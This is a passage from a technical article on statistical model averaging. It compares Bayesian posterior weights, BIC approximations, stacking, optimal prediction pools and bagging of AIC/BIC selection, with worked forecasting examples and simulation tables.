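| 1 | 99.995% | 0.000000002 | 0.0031 |

Using the mean log odds is a poor approximation when d is large, so the last column averages over the full normal distribution of the log odds instead. At d = 1, the typical sample leaves almost no doubt about which model is true, but in about 4% of samples the more probable model still has a weight below 90%. Those samples account for nearly all of the expected gain.

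Both columns rise and then fall. The gain at the mean log odds peaks near d = 1.2/√n, which is 0.27 for 20 observations. The gain averaged over all samples peaks at a larger distance, near d = 2.2/√n, or 0.49. In either case the peak moves towards zero as data accumulate, and its height shrinks in proportion to 1/n. (A similar peak appears when the forecaster has to estimate the models' coefficients.)

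The claim that averaging helps most when models disagree therefore holds only for fixed weights. When the weights come from data, averaging improves most on selecting a single model if the models differ enough for the choice to matter but not enough for the data to have shown clearly which is better. When the models' predictions are one standard deviation apart, averaging gains a lot over selection for the first few observations and almost nothing after fifty.

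These gains are substantial relative to the error caused by selecting the wrong model. At d = 0.5, selection picks the wrong model in 13% of samples, which adds 0.033 to its expected squared error, and averaging removes 28% of that added error. At d = 0.1, the added error is only 0.004, and averaging removes 42% of it.

Clarke simulated a case of strong disagreement by drawing 100 observations from one of three regressions that shared no explanatory variables, with every coefficient and the noise variance equal to one. Bayesian model averaging and selecting the most probable model both had an estimated squared error of 0.03 in the coefficients. A tie would be expected once nearly all the weight has gone to the true model. Clarke also summarises Yang's finding that selection does well relative to averaging only when noise is small, and does worse as noise increases. In the two-model example,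 more noise means a smaller d for the same distance in units sold, so it takes more data for the weight to move to the better model.

### When one model is nested in another

Many candidate models can make the same predictions. If the shop's sales really have a constant mean, the trend model is also correct but has an unnecessary parameter. Posterior weights behave very differently in this case.

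Suppose the smaller model fixes the mean at zero, and the larger one leaves it unknown, with a normal prior centred on zero. Let both the noise and the prior have a standard deviation of one. If z is the sample mean divided by its standard error, the odds on the smaller model, starting from even, are

√(n + 1) × exp(−(z²/2) × n/(n + 1))

If the true mean is zero, z is a standard normal variable at every sample size, so the exponential stays in the same range and only the square root grows. If the true mean is μ ≠ 0, z grows in proportion to √n, and the exponential shrinks roughly as exp(−nμ²/2). The table gives the odds in favor of the correct model, calculated from the mean log odds.

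| Observations | Odds on the smaller model if the true mean is 0 | Odds on the larger model if the true mean is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 to 1 | 1.5 to 1 |
| 100 | 6.1 to 1 | 39,000 to 1 |
| 1,000 | 19 to 1 | about 10⁵³ to 1 |
| 10,000 | 61 to 1 | about 10⁵⁴¹ to 1 |

The odds on a model that is too small fall exponentially as data accumulate, whereas the odds on a model with one unneeded parameter fall only as 1/√n. Reaching odds of 99 to 1 for the better model takes about 50 observations in the first case (right-hand column) and about 26,600 in the second (middle column). *Consistency of Bayes factors for linear models* (Moreno, Serrano-Pérez and Torres-Ruiz, 2025) gives the general rates for regression with several widely used priors. The odds on the larger model fall as n to the power −p/2 when it has p unneeded variables, and grow exponentially when it is the true model.

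The same asymmetry appears in *Bayesian causal discovery* (2025), which studies how to infer from data which variables influence which others. In its simulations with three variables, 50,000 observations were enough to show the exponential rate when the true structure had every possible link. When the true structure lacked a link, the simulations ran to 15 million observations, because theory predicted much slower convergence.

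The larger model fits at least as well, but it loses weight because its prior spreads probability over many values of the mean. After n observations, the plausible values occupy only about 1/√n of the range the prior allowed, and the probability the model placed on the rest was wasted. Chib and Kuffner show this by splitting the log Bayes factor into a ratio of likelihoods, a ratio of prior densities and a ratio of posterior densities. The penalty comes from the posterior densities, because they become more concentrated as the data narrow the range of plausible parameter values.

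Posterior weight moves slowly away from a model with an unneeded parameter, but this does little harm to forecasts. If the true mean is zero, the larger model's estimate of it approaches zero, with a typical error of 1/√n standard deviations after n observations. At 100 observations the larger model still has a weight of about 14%, but the two models' predictions differ by only about 0.1 standard deviations. Averaging then moves the forecast by 0.014 standard deviations and increases the squared error by about 0.0002 compared with always using the smaller model.

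A small but real effect causes more trouble. Suppose the true mean is 0.1. The larger model forecasts better from about 100 observations onwards, when the variance of its estimate falls below the smaller model's squared bias of 0.01. Yet at that point the mean log odds still correspond to odds of 3.7 to 1 in favour of the smaller model, and they continue to favour it until about 530 observations. The weights lag because they reflect the whole record, including the early weeks when the larger model forecast badly because it had too little data. *Adaptive Nonparametric Perturbations of Parametric Models with Generalized Bayes* (2024) uses the term Bartlett–Lindley effect for this preference for the simpler model until there is enough data to show that it is wrong.

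For nested models, then, the weights stay divided only within a narrow range of distances between the models. Hong and Preston (2008), in *Bayesian Averaging, Prediction and Nonnested Model Selection*, describe this as the case in which two models are "just close enough" but "not too close". In this example, the larger model's advantage in fit grows as nμ²/2, where μ is the true mean, and its penalty grows as (log n)/2. The two balance when μ is near √(log n/n), which is 0.21 for 100 observations and 0.03 for 10,000. If the true mean is much larger than this, the weight goes to the larger model, and if it is much smaller, the weight goes to the smaller one. Hong and Preston conclude that averaging can outperform both nested models when the weights remain divided. They suggest that this closeness may explain why averages so often do well in economic forecasting, even though in theory one model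 should eventually receive all the weight.

### A limit on the cost of averaging

A forecaster who averages has to give some weight to models that turn out to be worse. Under the log score, there is a simple limit on what this can cost. Hong and Preston write the density of the data under the whole set of models as the sum of the marginal likelihoods, each multiplied by its prior weight:

m = π₁m₁ + π₂m₂ + …

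No term in this sum is negative, so m is at least as large as the term for any one model k. Taking logarithms and reversing the signs gives

−log m ≤ −log mₖ + log(1/πₖ)

The chain rule also applies to m, whose factors are the one-step-ahead densities of the Bayesian model average. The left side is therefore the average's total log loss, the negative of its total log score, and −log mₖ is model k's total log loss. The average's total log loss exceeds the best model's by at most log(1/prior weight), where the prior weight is the best model's, however long the series.

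With three equally probable candidates, the limit is log 3, or about 1.1, which is 0.007 a week over the shop's 150 weeks. The limit grows with the logarithm of the number of models, so with 1,000 equally probable candidates it is still only 6.9. If the forecaster never updated the equal weights, the average could trail the best model by up to log 3 every week.

Bayes' theorem also shows that the average trails model k by exactly the logarithm of the ratio of k's posterior weight to its prior weight. If we use the BIC weights as posterior weights, the weight on the shop's constant-mean model has risen from one third to 50%, so the average trails that model by log 1.5, or about 0.4, over all 150 weeks. The average leads the other two models, whose weights have fallen.

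The proof requires no assumptions about how the data arose, so the limit holds for any sequence of outcomes, even one chosen to make the forecasts bad. But the limit compares the average only with the best single candidate. If all the candidates forecast badly, the average may too, and some fixed combination of them might have done far better. The limit is also specific to log loss and gives no similar guarantee for squared error.

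### BIC weights as approximate posterior weights

Calculating a marginal likelihood means averaging the likelihood over every possible parameter value, which is often difficult. BIC avoids the integral by approximating it near its peak. In large samples the likelihood is close to a bell-shaped curve around the best-fitting parameter values. Its width in each of the k parameters is proportional to 1/√n, and the prior density hardly changes across so narrow a peak. The integral is then roughly the height of the peak times its volume times the prior density there. Schorning and colleagues write the result, known as the Laplace approximation, in logarithms as

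log m ≈ ℓ − (k/2) log n + (k/2) log 2π − ½ log |J| + log(prior density at the peak)

where ℓ is the maximised log-likelihood and |J| measures how sharply the likelihood curves, per observation. The first two terms grow with n. BIC keeps those two, multiplied by −2, and drops the others. This is why BIC weights approximate posterior weights.

For two nested models that differ by one parameter, the BIC odds in favor of the smaller model are √n × exp(−λ/2), where n is the number of observations and λ is the likelihood-ratio statistic. For the shop, λ is 4.0 when the trend model is compared with the constant mean, so the odds in favor of the constant mean are √150 × exp(−2), or 1.66 to 1. These odds match the models' weights, which are 50% for the constant mean and 30% for the trend.

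The terms that BIC drops stay roughly constant as n grows, so they don't affect which model ends up with more weight, but they can multiply the odds by a fixed factor at every sample size. They cancel under the unit information prior, which carries about as much information as a single observation. In the earlier example with an unknown mean, a prior with a standard deviation of one is a unit information prior. With 100 observations and a sample mean two standard errors from zero, the exact odds on the smaller model are 1.39 to 1, and BIC gives 1.35 to 1.

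Critics have argued that this prior is too wide and makes BIC favour simple models too much. Hoeting, Madigan and colleagues (1999), in *Bayesian model averaging*, acknowledge the criticism and cite sociological examples by Weakliem in which the prior is clearly too wide. They add that because BIC is cautious, a researcher can be fairly confident that the data support an effect if BIC weights favour including it. They suggest reporting BIC results as a baseline beside results from other priors.

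### Sensitivity to priors on parameters

Once there is a reasonable amount of data, the width of a parameter's prior has little effect on the parameter's estimate but a much larger effect on the model weights. The next table uses the unknown-mean example again, with 100 observations and a sample mean of 0.2, which is two standard errors from zero. Only the standard deviation of the larger model's prior changes.

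| Prior standard deviation | Larger model's prediction | Posterior weight on the smaller model | Averaged prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.100 | 34% | 0.066 |
| 1 | 0.198 | 58% | 0.083 |
| 10 | 0.200 | 93% | 0.014 |

Widening the prior from 1 to 10 changes the larger model's prediction by only 1%, but it multiplies the odds against that model by almost ten, and the averaged prediction falls by more than 80%. As the prior widens without limit, the smaller model's weight approaches 100%, whatever the data. This is one form of Lindley's paradox, and it is why Chib and Kuffner restrict their results to proper priors, which integrate to one.

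Steel warns that this sensitivity does not vanish as the sample grows. A prior that changes the odds tenfold does so at every sample size, but the odds still go to zero or infinity, and the prior changes only how long they take. If the true mean is 0.5, the larger model needs about 20 more observations to overcome a tenfold handicap. If the true mean is zero, the odds on the smaller model grow only as √n, so it needs 100 times as many observations to overcome the same handicap.

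*Concentration of posterior probabilities and normalized L0 criteria* (2018) shows that the posterior weight on models with unneeded parameters shrinks as a power of the prior's dispersion, and that a dispersion equal to the sample size n reproduces BIC's rate. A wide prior therefore excludes unneeded parameters quickly, but it may also exclude small real effects.

Some priors prevent the posterior weight from concentrating on the better model. In regression, statisticians often set the prior variance of the coefficients to g times the sampling variance of their estimates. The sampling variance shrinks as data accumulate, so the prior narrows too unless g grows with the sample size, n. If g is fixed, an unneeded parameter is penalised by a factor of about √(1 + g), however large the sample. In 2008, Liang and colleagues proposed a prior for g that did not depend on n. Moreno and colleagues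 report that its Bayes factor fails to settle on the smaller model when that model is true, a failure that led Liang and colleagues to introduce a version that does depend on n. Moreno and colleagues also find that when the number of variables grows in proportion to the sample size, every Bayes factor they studied fails to settle on some models even when they are true.

### Average performance and results on real data

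Bayesian model averaging is optimal in a sense that depends on the same priors. Steel cites Raftery and Zheng (2003), in *Discussion*, for the result that its point predictions minimise prior-weighted mean squared error and that its intervals are calibrated. Suppose we draw a model according to the prior weights, draw its parameters from their priors, generate data, and forecast the next observation. Over many repetitions, no other method would have a lower mean squared error, and the 90% intervals from Bayesian model averaging would contain the outcome 90% of the time.

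The guarantee covers the average over all these draws, so other methods can do better for a particular truth. If the shop's sales have a constant mean, a forecaster who always uses the constant-mean model will beat one who averages. The result is more useful the more closely the priors match the range of situations the forecaster will meet. It also requires the true model to be among the candidates. If it isn't, the weights still tend to concentrate on the candidate closest to the truth in Kullback–Leibler divergence.

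Forecast intervals are calibrated only if they include the uncertainty about which model is right. The variance of the averaged forecast distribution is the weighted mean of the models' own variances plus their disagreement. A forecaster who selects one model leaves the disagreement out. With BIC weights, the shop's three predictions have a disagreement of 6.8, which raises the forecast variance only from 441 to 448, so ignoring it would make the intervals less than 1% too narrow. Leaving out the disagreement matters more when the noise is small or the models' predictions are far apart, provided the data do not yet strongly favor one model.

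Evidence from real data is modest but favours averaging. Hoeting and colleagues report that it improved predictions on new data in their examples. In one example, researchers fitted models to some patients with cirrhosis of the liver and used the models to sort other patients into risk groups. Of the patients that averaging placed in the high-risk group, 81% died, compared with 75% for stepwise selection, which adds and removes variables one at a time, and 72% for the single most probable model. A higher figure means the method identified high-risk patients more accurately.

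In a comment printed with the article, David Draper calculated standard errors of five to six percentage points for these rates and called the result "hardly a rousing victory". The death rates in the low- and medium-risk groups combined were nearly the same, at 18%, 19% and 17%. Draper thought that averaging over many random divisions of the patients would probably show a statistically significant difference, but one of little practical importance.

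Draper suggested that the ratio of observations to explanatory variables determines how much averaging can gain, since searching through models should do little harm when that ratio is high. To test this, Draper fitted a model to body fat data with 251 observations, using all 13 explanatory variables without selection or averaging. The model's 90% intervals contained 86.4% of new observations. On simulated data with the same means and correlations but ten times as many observations, they contained 89.2%.

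## Choosing weights when none of the models is correct

Posterior weights rest on the assumption that one of the candidate models generated the data, which forecasters seldom believe. Statisticians call a set of models misspecified when it does not include the true process. A mixture of several models from such a set may forecast better than any one of them.

### The closest model takes all the weight

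Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017), in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, explain that posterior weights still normally concentrate on one model, the closest to the truth in Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If p is the true density and q a model's density, the divergence is

KL = expected value of log p(y) − log q(y), with y drawn from p

A model's Kullback-Leibler divergence from the truth is the log score a forecaster expects to lose by using the model instead of the truth. The log Bayes factor is the difference between two models' total log scores, so with each observation it grows on average by the difference between their divergences. Any difference, however small, eventually gives the closer model all the weight.

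In this example, two models again make fixed predictions d standard deviations apart, and the true mean lies exactly halfway between them, so an equally weighted average predicts it perfectly. Both models have a divergence of d²/8, so the log odds between them don't rise or fall on average. But each observation still moves the log odds at random, and after n observations they are normally distributed with mean zero and variance nd². With a weight of w on one model, the averaged prediction misses the true mean by (w − ½)d. The table uses d = 0.5, starts from even odds and measures squared error as before, in units of the noise variance.

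| Observations | Samples in which one model has odds of 99 to 1 or more | Expected squared error with posterior weights |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4% | 0.027 |
| 100 | 36% | 0.044 |
| 1,000 | 77% | 0.056 |
| 10,000 | 93% | 0.061 |

The averaged forecast gets worse as data accumulate, and its error approaches 0.0625, the error of either model alone. The log odds also keep crossing zero, so a model with nearly all the weight at one sample size may have almost none at a larger one.

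An exact tie is unlikely in practice, but a near tie is almost as bad. If the true mean lies 45% of the way from model A to model B, the best average puts 55% on A and 45% on B. But the mean log odds reach 99 to 1 in favour of A after about 370 observations.

### Averaging posterior weights over resamples

Huggins and Miller (2020), in *Robust and Reproducible Model Selection Using Bagged Posteriors*, prove that this behaviour is general. When two distinct models fit equally badly, the posterior probability of either approaches 1 in half of all large data sets and 0 in the other half. They study a remedy called BayesBag, which works as follows:

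1. Draw a bootstrap resample of the data.
2. Calculate every model's posterior probability from the resample.
3. Repeat this 50 to 100 times and average each model's probabilities.

BayesBag averages the models' posterior probabilities across resamples, whereas bagging a selection rule picks one model in each. Suppose two models are equally wrong. If the resamples are as large as the data set, each model's bagged probability approaches a uniform distribution between 0 and 1 as the data set grows. If the resamples are much smaller than the data set but still grow fast enough with it, the probability approaches one half. In the halfway example, a uniformly distributed weight gives an expected squared error of d²/12, or 0.021, which is a third of the error that ordinary posterior weights approach. The half-and-half average has no error.

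BayesBag also makes strong support for the worse model rarer. Suppose one model is better, and its expected lead in log-likelihood is twice the standard deviation of that lead. In large samples, ordinary posterior weights then give almost everything to the worse model in about 1 data set in 44. By Huggins and Miller's formula, BayesBag gives the better model a probability below 10% in only about 1 in 1,900. (They print an even smaller figure, 7 in 100,000, which does not follow from the formula.)

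They simulated regressions with many highly correlated explanatory variables, using 50 data sets for each setting. When the true relationship was linear, as the models assumed, BayesBag and ordinary posterior probabilities were similar, with BayesBag's slightly closer to the prior. When the true relationship was cubic, some pairs of variables were equally useful substitutes. Ordinary posterior probabilities were close to 1 for one variable and 0 for the other, and which variable got the high probability varied between data sets. BayesBag's probabilities were spread between the extremes.

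Huggins and Miller also reconstructed the family tree of 13 whale species under five models of genetic evolution. For each model, they found the smallest set of trees that held 99% of the posterior probability. With ordinary posteriors, the simplest model's set shared at most 0.1% of its probability with any other model's set, so the models' conclusions contradicted each other. With BayesBag, the overlap rose to about 30% to 50% with the other DNA models and 3% to 8% with a model of amino acids. The researchers could measure this gain in consistency without knowing the true tree. Their theory covers only independent observations, and they leave extending it to time series for later work.

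### What posterior weights are for

BayesBag makes posterior probabilities steadier, but each is still the probability that a single model is the correct one. Minka (2002), in *Bayesian model averaging is not model combination*, calls Bayesian averaging "soft model selection". The method assumes that exactly one candidate produced all the data, and spreads the weight only because there is too little data to tell which. Minka was replying to experiments by Pedro Domingos in which Bayesian averaging did worse than other ways of combining models, and argued that this result was to be expected.

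Minka's example has three overlapping circles and a set of points. Points inside at least two of the circles belong to one class, and the rest belong to the other. Each circle is a candidate rule that assigns the points inside it to the first class. A majority vote of the three rules classifies every point correctly. But one circle fits slightly better than the others, so as data accumulate, Bayesian averaging moves its weight to that circle and becomes less accurate. Minka notes that this would happen even if the rules' error rates were 20% and 19.99%.

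Bayesian methods can still find good combinations if, as Minka suggests, the forecaster treats every possible weighted combination as a separate hypothesis. The posterior then concentrates on the best combination, which in the example is the equal vote. Höge, Guthke and Nowak (2020), in *Bayesian model weighting*, draw the same distinction after comparing several methods on a groundwater problem. They conclude that, among those methods, only Bayesian stacking aims to improve predictions by combining models, while the others average as a precaution while working toward a single best model.

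### Stacking

For point forecasts, stacking looks for the best combination in four steps:

1. Leave out one observation, fit every candidate to the rest, and record each candidate's prediction of the missing value.
2. Repeat this for every observation.
3. Find the weights for which the weighted average of the recorded predictions has the smallest total squared error.
4. Refit every candidate to all the data and average their new predictions with those weights.

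Leaving observations out matters because a complex model fits the data used to estimate it too well and would otherwise get too much weight.

In the halfway example, stacking picks the weights that bring the average closest to the sample mean. It needs data to estimate those weights, so at 20 observations its expected squared error is 0.029, slightly worse than the 0.027 from posterior weights. With more data, stacking converges on the right weights, and its error falls to 0.010 at 100 observations and 0.001 at 1,000, while the error from posterior weights rises to 0.044 and then 0.056.

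Clarke also tested stacking in the three-regression simulation described earlier, and included cases where the true model was not among the candidates. The three candidates contained variables 1 to 3, 4 to 6 and 7 to 9 respectively. The table shows the estimated squared error in the coefficients for four true models.

| Variables in the true model | Posterior weights | Stacking | Most probable model alone |
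|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 0.03 | 0.043 | 0.03 |
| 1, 2, 4, 7 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| 1, 2, 4, 10 | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.57 |
| 1, 2, 10, 11 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

Posterior weights did better than stacking when the true model was a candidate, and worse when the true model took variables from more than one candidate. In the last row, only the first candidate contains anything useful and no combination of candidates can supply the missing variables, so concentrating the posterior weight on the first candidate did not reduce accuracy.

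Requiring the weights to sum to one can make forecasts worse. In the second row, the variables are independent, so each candidate correctly estimates the effects of the variables it includes. Adding the three predictions, each with a weight of one, would reproduce the true model, whereas any average shrinks at least some of the effects. *Model Averaging Is Better Than Model Selection* notes that the best weights may not sum to one when no true model exists or can be identified. In another of Clarke's simulations, the true model had six terms, and each of the six candidates had three of these and one wrong term. The error was 1.61 with posterior weights, 1.03 with non-negative stacking weights that summed to one, and 0.56 with unrestricted stacking weights.

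Zhu and Zou (2023), in *Stability and L_2-penalty in Model Averaging*, find that unrestricted weights tend to become extreme when the candidate models are correlated, which makes the average predict poorly. They keep the weights moderate by penalizing the sum of their squares.

Posterior weights performed better when the list of candidates was rich. Clarke used every regression that can be formed from four variables as a candidate. With the true model on the list, posterior weights and stacking both had an error of 0.14. When the truth also contained the product of two variables, which no candidate included, posterior weights had an error of 1.20 and the best version of stacking 1.22. When it contained the square of a variable instead, the errors were 1.61 for posterior weights and 1.58 for the best version of stacking. Clarke concludes that stacking is more robust when the candidates approximate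 the truth poorly, and suggests using it to narrow the list before using posterior weights.

### Weights for whole distributions

Ordinary stacking uses only point forecasts, so it can produce a strange probability distribution. Yao and colleagues give an example in which the data are normal with mean 3.4 and standard deviation 1, and the eight candidate models have the same standard deviation and means of 1 through 8. Putting 60% of the weight on the model with mean 3 and 40% on the model with mean 4 gives an average of 3.4. Putting 66% on the model with mean 1 and 34% on the model with mean 8 gives almost the same average, and so almost the same squared error, but the resulting distribution has two humps and little probability near 3.4.

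Yao and colleagues therefore choose the weights that maximise

Σ log [w₁p₁(yᵢ) + w₂p₂(yᵢ) + …]

where pⱼ(yᵢ) is the density that model j gives to observation i after fitting to the others. In their example, posterior weights settle on the model with mean 3, whose KL divergence from the truth is 0.08. The 60–40 mixture has a divergence of about 0.01. It is not zero, because mixing distributions with different means makes the forecast slightly too wide. In 500 simulations, stacking scored better than posterior weights at all but the smallest sample sizes.

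The researchers also added copies of the model with mean 4 to the list. Every entry had the same prior weight, so each copy increased that model's total posterior weight and made the Bayesian average worse. Copies don't change the result of stacking because they add no new combinations of forecasts.

In a further test, 15 variables each had an effect, but each candidate regression contained only one of them. Stacking of distributions did best, even in small samples. Bayesian averaging beat selection, but its advantage disappeared as the weights concentrated on one model. When the candidates included the full regression, most methods found it in large samples, but Bayesian averaging did not, which Yao and colleagues attribute to the priors for the coefficients. Stacking was unstable when data were very scarce, and its estimates of predictive accuracy were poor with fewer than five observations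 per parameter.

For time series, forecasters can use each model's past one-step-ahead forecasts instead of leaving observations out. Geweke and Amisano (2009), in *Optimal Prediction Pools*, choose the weights with the highest total log score over those forecasts. If all the weight is on model A, moving a little to model B raises the score when the average of

(density B gave the outcome) / (density A gave the outcome)

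exceeds one. If A is true, the expected ratio is exactly one, so B cannot help. In the halfway example, it is exp(d²/4 × 2), or 1.13, so both models belong in the pool.

A model can have the best record and still get no weight. Suppose model A assigns a density of 0.4 to the outcome on each of two days, model B assigns 0.1 and 1.0, and model C assigns 1.0 and 0.1. A has the highest total log score of the three. But an equal mixture of B and C assigns 0.55 on both days, and giving A any weight would lower the mixture's score.

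Geweke and Amisano applied the method to six models of daily returns on the S&P 500 index, with 7,324 forecasts from 1976 to 2005. The best single model was t-GARCH, in which volatility depends on recent shocks and large moves are more common than under a normal distribution. Its total log score was 19 points higher than the runner-up's, which as a Bayes factor would be odds of about 180 million to 1. But the best pool gave substantial weight to three models and scored about 50 points more than t-GARCH. The best pool of two models did not include t-GARCH and scored 37 points more than it.

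A fixed set of weights may also be too rigid, since one model may do well in cities and another in the countryside. *Ensemble Prediction via Covariate-dependent Stacking* (Wakayama and Sugasawa, 2024) lets the weights vary smoothly with location or other variables, and penalises weights that vary too much. In simulations and an application to land prices, the paper reports more accurate predictions than from conventional averaging, especially where some models missed part of the pattern. Letting the weights vary means there is more to estimate, which can offset the gain.

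### The cost of estimating weights

Equal weights avoid this cost entirely. Write ŵ for the estimated weight on forecast f₁ and w̄ for the mean of that estimate over many samples. The combined forecast is

ŵf₁ + (1 − ŵ)f₂ = [w̄f₁ + (1 − w̄)f₂] + (ŵ − w̄)(f₁ − f₂)

The part in brackets is a forecast with fixed weights, and the rest is error from estimating them. Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues (2016), in *The forecast combination puzzle*, show that, for unbiased forecasts and an independently estimated weight, this adds

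variance of ŵ × V

to the error variance, where V is the variance of f₁ − f₂. V is four times the expected disagreement under equal weights, so mistakes in the weights cost more when the models disagree more. If the forecaster estimates the weight from the same data as the forecasts, the average may also be biased, even though the separate forecasts are not. The result can be worse than a single model.

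Equal weights also increase the error variance if the best weight, w*, is not one half. The increase is (w* − ½)²V, because the variance is a quadratic function of the weight. If the estimated weight, ŵ, is centred on w*, V cancels when we compare equal and estimated weights, and equal weights are more accurate whenever w* is within one standard error of one half.

Suppose the best weight is 60%, so the standard error of the estimated weight must fall below ten percentage points. If the weight is estimated by least squares and the errors are independent over time, this takes about 24 past forecasts when the two models' errors are uncorrelated, 73 when their correlation is 0.5, and 970 when it is 0.95.

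For the airline forecasts, the best weights for that year would have lowered the equal-weight average's error of 150 by only 0.1. Weights estimated from twelve such months would have a standard error of about 27 percentage points and would add about 12 to that error.

Smith and Wallis (2009), in *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, reached this explanation through simulations and a re-examination of earlier forecasts of economic output. They recommend that forecasters who estimate weights ignore the correlation between the models' errors. Suppose two models have error variances of 1 and 1.1 and a correlation of 0.95. The optimal formula gives the better model 97% of the weight, but if chance reverses the two estimated variances, that model's weight falls to 3%. Ignoring the correlation gives the better model 52% of the weight, which falls only to 48% if the estimates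 are reversed. Smith and Wallis also found that, in the economic forecasts, the advantage of equal weights was too small to matter in practice.

Estimating weights is worthwhile when equal weights would be far from the best ones. Dormann, Calabrese and colleagues (2018) conclude in *Model averaging in ecology* that this is typically so when many of the candidate models are inadequate. If two of ten models are unbiased and the other eight predict 3 units too high, the equal-weight average is 2.4 units too high. Even roughly estimated weights can remove most of that bias.

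A forecaster can also use past accuracy to discard poor models and then weight the rest equally. For the share index, Geweke and Amisano gave equal weights to the three models in their best pool and got a total log score of −9,265.6, slightly better than the −9,267.8 from weights re-estimated each day on past data. However, they had identified those three models from the whole sample, which a forecaster at the time could not have done.

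## Whether AIC and BIC are stable, and what bagging does to them

The argument against bagging AIC and BIC is that bagging helps only when predictions vary between resamples, and the predictions AIC and BIC select vary little. Breiman proved the first claim. The second is true in large samples if we compare the variation with the size of the predictions, but not if we compare it with their standard error, which is the right scale for measuring what bagging gains or loses.

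### Why bagging needs variation

Breiman considered an ideal form of bagging, in which the forecaster can draw any number of fresh data sets from the true process. Write f(L) for the prediction a procedure makes from data set L, f̄ for the mean of these predictions over all data sets, and y for the outcome. Squaring the error and taking the mean over data sets gives

E(y − f(L))² = y² − 2yf̄ + E f(L)²

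The mean of a square is never smaller than the square of the mean, so the last term is at least f̄². Therefore

E(y − f(L))² ≥ (y − f̄)²

The two sides differ by the variance of the prediction across data sets. This is the same identity as the one for disagreement, with data sets in place of models. A procedure that makes nearly the same prediction from every data set therefore has almost nothing to gain from averaging.

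Forecasters have only one data set and must resample it. The resamples vary around that data set rather than around the truth, so bagging can add error. Suppose a forecaster estimates the square of a mean by squaring the average of n observations with variance σ². The estimate is too high by σ²/n on average, because the sample average varies. Each resample's average varies around the sample average by about the same amount, so bagging adds another σ²/n and doubles the bias. If the mean and standard deviation are both one and n is 100, bagging raises the mean squared error from 0.0403 to 0.0406.

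Small effects like this are typical of smooth procedures. Bagging leaves a plain average unchanged. For a broad class of smooth statistics, *Analyzing Bagging* (Bühlmann and Yu, 2002) cites a proof by Buja and Stuetzle that bagging changes the mean squared error only by terms of order 1/n², sometimes for the worse.

### Breiman's classification of procedures

Breiman classed decision trees, neural networks and subset selection in linear regression as unstable, and nearest-neighbour methods as stable. Bagging lowered the squared error of regression trees by 21% to 46% on five data sets. It left the error rates of nearest-neighbour classifiers unchanged on all six data sets where Breiman tried it. These classifiers copy the class of the most similar past case, so with two classes, bagging can change the answer only if that case is missing from at least half of the resamples. Each resample includes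 the case with probability 63%, so the chance that it is missing from at least half of 100 resamples is below 1%.

A companion article, *Heuristics of Instability and Stabilization in Model Selection* (Breiman, 1996), calls a procedure unstable if a small change in the data can cause large changes in its predictors. It ranks subset selection as the least stable of four regression methods. Changing a single observation can change which subset of variables fits best. Ridge regression, which shrinks all the coefficients smoothly, ranks among the most stable.

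The cause is easiest to see when the explanatory variables are uncorrelated. Subset selection keeps a coefficient's estimate if z, the estimate divided by its standard error, exceeds a threshold c in absolute value, and otherwise sets it to zero. Another of the four methods, the garotte, multiplies every estimate by z²/(z² + c²). With c = 1.41, moving z from 1.40 to 1.43 raises the subset-selection estimate from 0 to 1.43 standard errors, but the garotte's only from 0.69 to 0.72.

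AIC and BIC work the same way as subset selection. When two nested models differ by one coefficient, the likelihood-ratio statistic λ is approximately z². AIC keeps the extra coefficient when λ exceeds 2, so c is √2, or 1.41. For BIC, c is √(log n), which is 2.24 for the shop's 150 weeks.

A small change in the data is more likely to alter the choice when there are many candidates. Deleting one week from the shop's record typically changes the trend's z by about 1/√150, or 0.08. Since z is 2, losing one week is very unlikely to change AIC's choice between the trend and the constant mean. But 30 explanatory variables can form more than a billion subsets, and some of them will have almost the same AIC. Wakayama and Sugasawa warn more generally that criteria such as AIC may select a different model after a slight change in the data, which makes predictions unstable.

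### Three meanings of stability

A forecaster who calls AIC stable could mean the chosen model, the size of the prediction, or the prediction relative to its standard error. For example, the shop's trend adds 6 units to the constant-mean forecast, with a standard error of 3.

The choice of model is often unstable. Suppose the true contribution of the trend is also two standard errors. AIC would then select the trend in 72% of new 150-week records and the constant mean in the other 28%, so two forecasters with separate records would choose different models 40% of the time. If the true slope is zero, BIC eventually settles on the constant mean as the record grows, but AIC never settles on either model.

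The claim that AIC and BIC are stable is correct when the prediction is measured in units. Bühlmann and Yu call a prediction stable if it converges to some fixed value as the sample grows, whether or not that value is correct. At AIC's threshold, the shop's forecast jumps by 1.41 standard errors, which is 4.2 units. With a record 100 times as long, the standard error would be a tenth as large, and the jump would be 0.4 units. BIC's jump would fall from 6.7 units to 0.9.

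Measured in standard errors, however, AIC's jump is 1.41 at every sample size, while BIC's grows from 2.24 to 3.10 in the longer record. Bühlmann and Yu show that a coefficient with this kind of threshold meets their definition of stability, but fails it once they multiply the coefficient by √n to keep the standard error constant. Strictly, a plain average also fails after this multiplication, because its sampling error no longer shrinks, but it still changes smoothly with the data instead of jumping as the thresholded coefficient does.

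The jump also makes bagging useful. Breiman listed MARS, a method that builds curves from bent straight lines, as an unstable procedure, but Bühlmann and Yu found that bagging only marginally reduces the variance of its basic component, a line that starts to rise at a point estimated from the data. That component's prediction has a kink at that point but no jump.

Forecasters can also try to measure instability directly. Cui and Yang describe simulations by Yang (2003) that link the benefits of averaging to uncertainty about which model to choose. They also cite a measure of estimation instability that Yuan and Yang (2005) used to decide between selection and averaging.

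### Bagging a yes-or-no decision

Bühlmann and Yu begin with the simplest jump, a procedure that returns 1 if the sample average is at or below some level and 0 if it is above. If the true mean is exactly at that level, the procedure returns 0 or 1 with equal probability, so its variance is 1/4, however large the sample.

The bagged version returns the share of resamples whose average is at or below the level. If the sample average is Z standard errors above it, this share is approximately Φ(−Z), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Z itself is a standard normal variable, and applying Φ to such a variable gives a uniform distribution between 0 and 1. The variance of a uniform distribution is 1/12, so bagging cuts the variance to a third. The mean is one half in both cases, so bagging adds no bias. (The bagged posterior probabilities of two equally wrong models have the same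 uniform distribution.)

Bagging lowers the mean squared error most when the true mean is at the threshold, where the decision is least certain. Bühlmann and Yu calculate that it still lowers the error when the true mean is anywhere within 2.3 standard errors of the threshold.

### Bagging a coefficient at AIC's threshold

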